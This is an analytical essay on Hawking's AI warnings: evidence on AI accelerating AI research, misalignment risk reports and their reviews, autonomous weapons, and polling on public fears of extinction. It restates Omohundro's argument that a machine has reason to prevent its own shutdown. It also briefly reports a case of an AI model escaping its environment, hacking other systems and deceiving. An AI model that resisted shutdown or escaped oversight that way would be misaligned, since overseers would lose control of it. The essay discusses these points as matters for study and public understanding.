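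The modern version of the argument is more precise about the mechanism. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, notes in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that some economic models predict many years of progress within months once AI agents automate AI research. AI developers now monitor their models for the ability to do this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, devoted a section of its February 2026 risk report to that ability, and METR (2026) reviewed the section in May.

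Progress has been fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) tracks it by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On tasks mostly involving software, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set. It doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post from early 2026 on the forum LessWrong, found the same pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November, so Hawking's interruption has not happened yet.

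These figures show that AI is improving quickly, including at work its own developers do, but not that AI is causing the improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration on several measures at about the time companies released the first reasoning models, in 2024. Those models used a new technique that works especially well on problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

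Google DeepMind has published more direct evidence that points the other way. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. That matters more than the share of code AI writes, because the work people still do limits how much faster the whole job can go. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the job would go only ten times faster.

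A month later, by contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior executives, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). An executive's remark is weaker evidence than measurements, though things may have changed in the meantime. Much of the disagreement may be over what the term means. Kavukcuoglu meant AI that helps to build its successors, while Hawking meant AI that improves itself "without human help". Going by the October figures, only the first is happening, and nobody knows how long that will remain true.

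### Competence, or a will of its own?

The chapter first describes the danger from a superintelligent machine as "a will of its own". A few paragraphs later, it describes the danger as competence without malice and compares people to ants in a flooded valley. The two descriptions can mean the same thing if a machine's "will" is just its steady pursuit of a goal that its designers set badly. But most readers will picture a machine that rebels, which is the idea Hawking was correcting when he wrote about the ants.

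Hawking's ant example is the better guide. It shows that someone can do great harm without meaning to, but it doesn't explain why a machine would have goals that lead it to do so. Its designers choose how to train it and can test it, which is some reassurance. It is less reassuring that a very intelligent machine would surely understand what they wanted, because it could understand human wishes without having any goal of satisfying them. The engineer in Hawking's example may know that ants do better in dry ground and still flood the valley.

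The chapter leaves out two better arguments that Hawking had made elsewhere. On Reddit, he gave Steve Omohundro's argument about survival and resources, and in Beijing he said that the existing tools for harnessing AI were inadequate. Someone who knows only the book gets the image of the ants and very little of the reasoning behind it.

The gap is clearest at the end of the chapter, where a questioner asks whether people can always pull the plug. Hawking answers with a joke in which people ask a computer whether there is a God, and it replies "There is now" and fuses the plug. The joke gives the machine a grandiose will of its own. Omohundro's argument provides a serious answer. A machine cannot achieve its goal if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, whatever the goal is.

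By 2026 companies were rating this risk. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, that report treats misalignment as one of three routes to catastrophe, alongside automated research and chemical or biological weapons.

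In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR agreed with the rating as a best guess, but for a worrying reason. It thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

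This is close to Hawking's point about competence. If limited ability keeps the models safe, they will become less safe as they improve, unless alignment or safeguards improve as well. The review does not show that today's models have dangerous goals, only that such goals could not be ruled out. But eleven years after the Reddit answers, one of the leading companies could not demonstrate to an outside reviewer that its models had the right goals.

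### Could people keep up?

The last step is the oldest part of Hawking's case and the easiest to criticise. He writes in the chapter that humans, "limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete and would be superseded". But for thousands of years people have competed by using tools, writing, laws and companies, which change much faster than genes, rather than relying on biological evolution. Hawking made this point himself in 1996, when he compared the growth of books with that of DNA.

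Hawking also suggests several ways for humans to keep up with computers. In Chapter 7, he says that the human race needs to become more complex if biological systems are to "keep ahead of electronic ones", and he expects people to redesign their DNA completely within a thousand years. On his own figures, that could be nine centuries too late. In Chapter 9, he prefers connecting brains to computers. He compares using electrodes on the skull to looking through frosted glass, and says that implants would work better but risk infection. He writes that a brain connected to the internet would have all of Wikipedia as a resource, but phones already give people that access without making them a match for a superintelligence.

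Institutions are a more serious answer, because a government or a large company can do things no individual could plan or understand, and it can make rules for machines as it does for people. But meetings and elections slow its decisions, which is a handicap against anything that redesigns itself in weeks.

The remaining option is AI itself, which the chapter says can augment human intelligence when used "as a toolkit". People might use some AI systems to check the work of others. This would let them keep pace with machines far beyond their own ability, but only if they could trust the systems doing the checking. So the best reply to Hawking's argument from evolution works only if people can solve the alignment problem, at least for those systems. If they can solve it in general, people and AI will have nothing to compete over. Slow human evolution would make a mistake harder to correct afterwards,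 but no more likely.

### Weapons, and who is in control

Hawking is most direct in the chapter when he discusses autonomous weapons, which don't require superintelligence. He writes that the world's militaries are "considering starting an arms race", a milder claim than he made in 2016, when he told King that governments already seemed to be in one. He asks where such a race would end, and whether anyone wants cheap AI weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", sold to criminals and terrorists. He also recalls the Flash Crash of 2010, when computerised trading made share prices suddenly collapse, and asks what the military equivalent would look like.

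The comparison with the stock market is a good one, and if anything it understates the danger. After such crashes, regulators installed circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a share when its price moves too fast. The Washington think tank CNAS (2018) points out that battlefields have no equivalent. No outside authority can stop two sides whose weapons react to each other within seconds.

Hawking's remedy is much weaker than his diagnosis. "The best time to stop the autonomous-weapons arms race is now," he writes, without saying how. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, had already raised this difficulty in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Arms Race Principle* (2017), an article about one of the Asilomar principles that Hawking endorsed. Weld hoped to avoid such a race, but complained that the principle did not "have any operational form". Each side can say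 that it is only improving its accuracy and would stop if the other relaxed. The treaty that Hawking mentions would need a way to check what each side's software does, which the chapter does not discuss.

In the same passage he asks whether people should arm AI systems at all, given the doubts about keeping control of them in the long run. His question links the two sides of a distinction he kept from the 2014 article, between who controls AI in the short term and whether anyone can control it in the long term. The distinction usefully separates a political problem from a technical one, but the two affect each other. Governments and companies racing to control AI have less time to find out whether they can keep control of it. If researchers did solve the control problem, superintelligent machines would do what their owners wanted, so who owned them would matter more than ever. The chapter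 leaves out his Cambridge warning about the few oppressing the many.

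## Did his warnings change what the public thinks about AI?

The press reported Hawking's warnings about AI widely, but far more people read his conclusions than read his reasons for them. There is some evidence that he helped shape how people describe the danger, but very little that he changed what they believe about it.

### Speeches and headlines

In Lisbon in November 2017, Hawking said nobody could know whether AI would help people infinitely, ignore them or "conceivably" destroy them. In the TechRadar article *Stephen Hawking warns AI could 'conceivably destroy' civilization*, the writer London explained that Hawking was describing possibilities and had been as optimistic as he was cautious, but the headline gave only the worst of the three outcomes. Fortune's headline on Detrick's report described him as unsure whether AI would end poverty or kill us all, which was both fair to the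 speech and hard to ignore.

The Christian Science Monitor's "robot uprising" headline about Hawking's March 2017 interview with The Times was further from what he said. Its reporter inferred that Hawking was "more likely alluding to" machines that people could not control, but the headline presented that inference as Hawking's own proposal.

Chinese state television treated his Beijing speech in much the same way. CGTN's *Will AI really lead to human extinction, as Hawking suggested at GMIC?* (2017) reported that he thought AI could be the best or the worst thing to happen to people, but it presented the investor Kai-Fu Lee as disagreeing with him. Lee told the conference that AI might destroy humanity one day, but not soon. He wanted people to think first about the wealth AI would create, misconduct by companies with the best technology and data, what people would do if AI took half of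 all jobs, and what AI developers should work on. Hawking's speech had also covered jobs and the use of personal data, so the two men differed mainly in emphasis.

The press has since quoted Hawking's warnings without regard to when he made them. In 2024 the British entertainment site LADbible ran a story headed *Stephen Hawking shared final warning for humanity shortly before he died*. The first warning it quotes is his BBC remark about the end of the human race, which he made more than three years before his death. The story also says his last book suggests that people could become as dumb as rocks compared with machines, though the passage it quotes mentions snails, not rocks. It includes none of his hopes for AI and advises readers to listen because Hawking was so clever. Business Insider had already used the BBC sentence in a story about an opinion poll. Journalists could add it to almost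 any article on AI, and readers had no way of telling that he had qualified it at the time and explained himself better later.

### How people described the danger

The best evidence that Hawking influenced how people talk about AI comes from Twitter. Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, studied how Twitter users linked AI with risk between 2007 and 2018. They used the theory of the social amplification of risk, which holds that a danger can seem larger or smaller depending on how people and institutions pass on news of it, whatever harm it has done. A disaster often starts this process, but Neri and Cozman found that experts started it for AI by taking public positions. The risk that people associated with AI was mostly existential, and that association became popular after the last quarter of 2014.

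The timing fits Hawking's BBC interview of 2 December 2014, but it fits other warnings just as well. Elon Musk had called AI our biggest existential threat that October, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out earlier in the year. Neri and Cozman note that showing how the idea spread would take a network analysis, which they left for a further study, so their results cannot separate Hawking's influence from Musk's. Twitter users are also not typical of the public, and someone who posts about a danger doesn't necessarily believe in it.

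Newspaper coverage of AI began to change well before 2014. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million New York Times articles from the thirty years to mid-2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI and paid three online workers to read each one, rate its optimism and mark any specific hopes or fears. They found that articles on AI had become much more common since late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, but the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s.

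That increase is based on only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz also counted a fear as present if just one of the three workers saw it. When they checked this rule on another topic, military uses of AI, about one in five of the paragraphs it picked out was wrongly included. But Reddit comments showed a similar rise between 2010 and 2015, which makes the trend more believable.

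Hawking did not start the worry about losing control of AI. One of the articles that Fast and Horvitz quote on the subject dates from 2009 and describes computer scientists debating whether to limit their research. A 2015 article does name him, and gives two reasons why "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking" worry. One reason is that machines are starting to make decisions without having any morality. Hawking made a different argument on Reddit that year, saying the danger came from machines that are very good at pursuing the wrong goals. So even where his name helped to make the danger news, the coverage did not always include his reasoning. Fast and Horvitz's data also end just as his last warnings begin, so they cannot show what effect those warnings had.

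Many people in Britain were familiar with the general idea. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports a survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population, about eight common hopes and fears for AI. One fear, labelled "Uprising", was that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us. Among respondents, 44% had come across this idea, 45% were concerned about it and only 7% were excited, while 30% thought it likely to come true and 16% unlikely. Cave and Dihal work at the Leverhulme Centre, so if anything they had a reason to look for Hawking's influence. But the survey did not ask where people had got their ideas, which the paper recommends as a subject for further research. When respondents described AI in their own words, only 14 mentioned fiction, and the only specific works named were films and television series, including *The Terminator* and *Star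 Trek*.

### What people believed

Within two weeks of the BBC interview, YouGov asked Americans about Hawking's prediction. Its *Young people most worried about A.I. apocalypse* (2014) reports that 78% expected scientists to develop full AI some day, but 27% thought it would probably lead to the end of humanity and 50% thought it probably would not. People under 30 were more likely to agree with Hawking (38%) than those over 65 (17%).

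The poll cannot show whether Hawking's name persuaded anyone, because YouGov did not ask a second group about the same prediction without mentioning him.

Four months after the interview, Monmouth University telephoned 1,005 American adults and found that 44% were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Worry did not rise with how much people had heard about recent developments in AI. It was 44% among those who had heard a lot, 42% among those who had heard a little and 47% among those who had heard nothing. This suggests that news about AI was not frightening people, but it is only indirect evidence about Hawking. The question was about developments in AI, not warnings, and people who follow the subject tend to be better educated, which may also affect how much they worry. Monmouth also repeated a question from 1987. The share who thought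 AI would do more harm than good had risen only from 39% to 42%, though the share who expected more good than harm had fallen from 20% to 11%.

*Paper Summary*, a post about research on American and Dutch adults, describes an experiment that tested Hawking's words directly. In ten surveys of 50 people each, participants answered questions about what might cause human extinction, watched or read one media item, and answered again. The items included a CNN video about Hawking's 2014 warning and a CNBC article about his Lisbon speech. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of participants rated AI a greater danger than they had before, and the Hawking video was apparently among the more effective items.

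So a Hawking clip can change people's answers, at least for a few minutes. But the researchers did not check how long the effect lasted, and 50 people is a small group. Participants could also easily guess what a video about the end of the human race was supposed to make them think. Outside an experiment, they might never have watched it, or might have heard a sceptic right after.

More recent polls show current opinion, but they are hard to compare with the early ones because, as Our World in Data notes, pollsters have rarely asked the same question about AI over many years. The closest thing to a series on extinction comes from YouGov, which began asking Americans in 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. MarketingProfs, a marketing website, reported the results for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reported those for June 2025. Two polls from 2026 include related questions.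 One is Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the other is a survey of 3,008 registered voters that Jain (2026) presented for the magazine The Argument in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

| Date | Source | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | YouGov | Would full AI lead to the end of humanity? | 27% probably would |
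| Spring 2015 | Monmouth University | Are you worried that AI could threaten the human race's existence? | 44% worried |
| April 2023 | YouGov | Are you concerned that AI will end the human race? | 46% concerned |
| Late 2024 | MarketingProfs | The same | 36% concerned |
| June 2025 | YouGov | The same | 43% concerned |
| Mid-2026 | Jain | Is human extinction because of AI likely? | 27% likely |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% concerned |

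The Monmouth and Quinnipiac questions are fairly similar, so worry has probably grown a great deal since 2015. It is less clear whether more people expect extinction. The figure was 27% in both 2014 and 2026, but the wording differed and the later poll covered only registered voters. Wording can matter a lot here. YouGov did not want respondents to take the danger for granted, so in one of its 2023 polls it listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, and asked about concern only if people had not called extinction by AI impossible.

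Hawking's warnings are a poor explanation for these changes. He died five years before YouGov's series began, and the same few quotations have circulated since his death. They cannot easily explain why concern fell by ten points and then mostly recovered. They also don't explain why concern later split along political lines. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who are concerned rises from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changes, from 45% to 44%.

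The arrival of chatbots fits the timing of the change in opinion better than Hawking's warnings do. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* also describes growing pessimism as chatbots became common. By April 2026, King's College London found that 41% of people in the UK were afraid of AI and only 24% thought it positive for humanity. The timing doesn't prove that chatbots caused the change, because there is no comparison group that missed their arrival.

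Many other well-known people have warned about AI since Hawking's death, but it is doubtful how much their warnings achieved. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the press covered it heavily. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that warnings from such authority figures made the public more interested in the danger.

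Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest a reason. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which American conservatives and liberals reacted to a script arguing for AI regulation. In July the script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. People who had dismissed the danger as scaremongering now found it plausible.

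Engagious did not test Hawking, who might have been more persuasive than the three AI company heads it did test. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. Still, Hawking never had an example like that to offer. He asked people to believe in a danger nobody had yet seen, based largely on an argument most of them knew only from headlines.

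### Critics and defenders

Martin Rees complained that people gave too much weight to Hawking's views on AI, and Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* makes a much harsher version of that complaint. It portrays Hawking as a celebrity pundit who did not understand the field, and says journalists preferred not to question him because doom sells. The site belongs to the Walter Bradley Center, which promotes a belief in human exceptionalism. The article's point about journalists is fair, but its technical case is weak. It claims that people cannot, by definition, design an intelligence greater than their own. People had already done so at least in Go, where AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, whom its designers could not have beaten themselves.

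The science writer Michael Brooks had almost the opposite complaint. In *The hawking of Stephen*, his New Statesman review of Hawking's last book, Brooks (2018) called its remarks on AI "curiously prosaic". He could not tell where Hawking's words ended and those of his colleagues and family began, and he thought the publishers had spent too long on marketing and not long enough on editing. He noted that Hawking had advertised opticians and a telephone company, and had been "fully complicit" in the selling of his name. But he recommended the book, as long as people read it as one man's thoughts and not as the words of an oracle. Mind Matters quotes his verdict on the AI passages with approval, which is odd given its own charge of doom-mongering. The chapter does contain alarming sentences, but most of it is mild, which might well surprise a reader who came to it from the headlines.

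A more serious criticism is that fear of superintelligence distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Cave and colleagues worry that people who picture AI as a robot will think about killer robots instead of biased algorithms. Surveys may add to that fear. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argues that merely asking AI researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. He declined to take part in one such survey.

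Recent polls give some reason to doubt that the public has been distracted. Quinnipiac University found that 52% of Americans worry more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worry more about AI agents acting on their own. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, so the fear of extinction can hardly be taking up much of their attention. Hawking also talked about weapons, jobs and inequality in most of his speeches. If his warnings about extinction did crowd out those subjects, the editors who cut those subjects from their coverage deserve much of the blame.

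Blair Hanley Frank, who covered AI for the technology site VentureBeat, made roughly this defence in the week Hawking died. Frank admitted to cringing whenever Hawking's name came up in conversations about AI, but feared that people would remember only which side Hawking had been on and forget his hopes for AI, his caution about dates and his point that the danger lay in indifference rather than malice. Frank was right about all of this, but Hawking was partly responsible for the simpler version of his views. He had agreed on Reddit that the media misrepresented warnings like his, yet he later told audiences about machines with a will of their own.

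His defenders can also say that he drew attention to a neglected subject. Many people at least trusted him to raise it. In Tellwut's *Artificial Intelligence*, an undated poll of about 1,600 visitors to a survey website, 53% said his warnings deserved attention and 12% said they did not, though people who choose to answer such a poll may not represent the wider public.

It is harder to show that the attention led to research. The Leverhulme Centre, which he helped to launch, already had its grant from the Leverhulme Trust when the University of Cambridge (2016) announced the launch, the day before he spoke. His warnings in 2014 and 2015 may have made such a grant easier to win, but there is no evidence of this in the announcement. The announcement quotes his line about the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, so journalists had it before he gave the speech.
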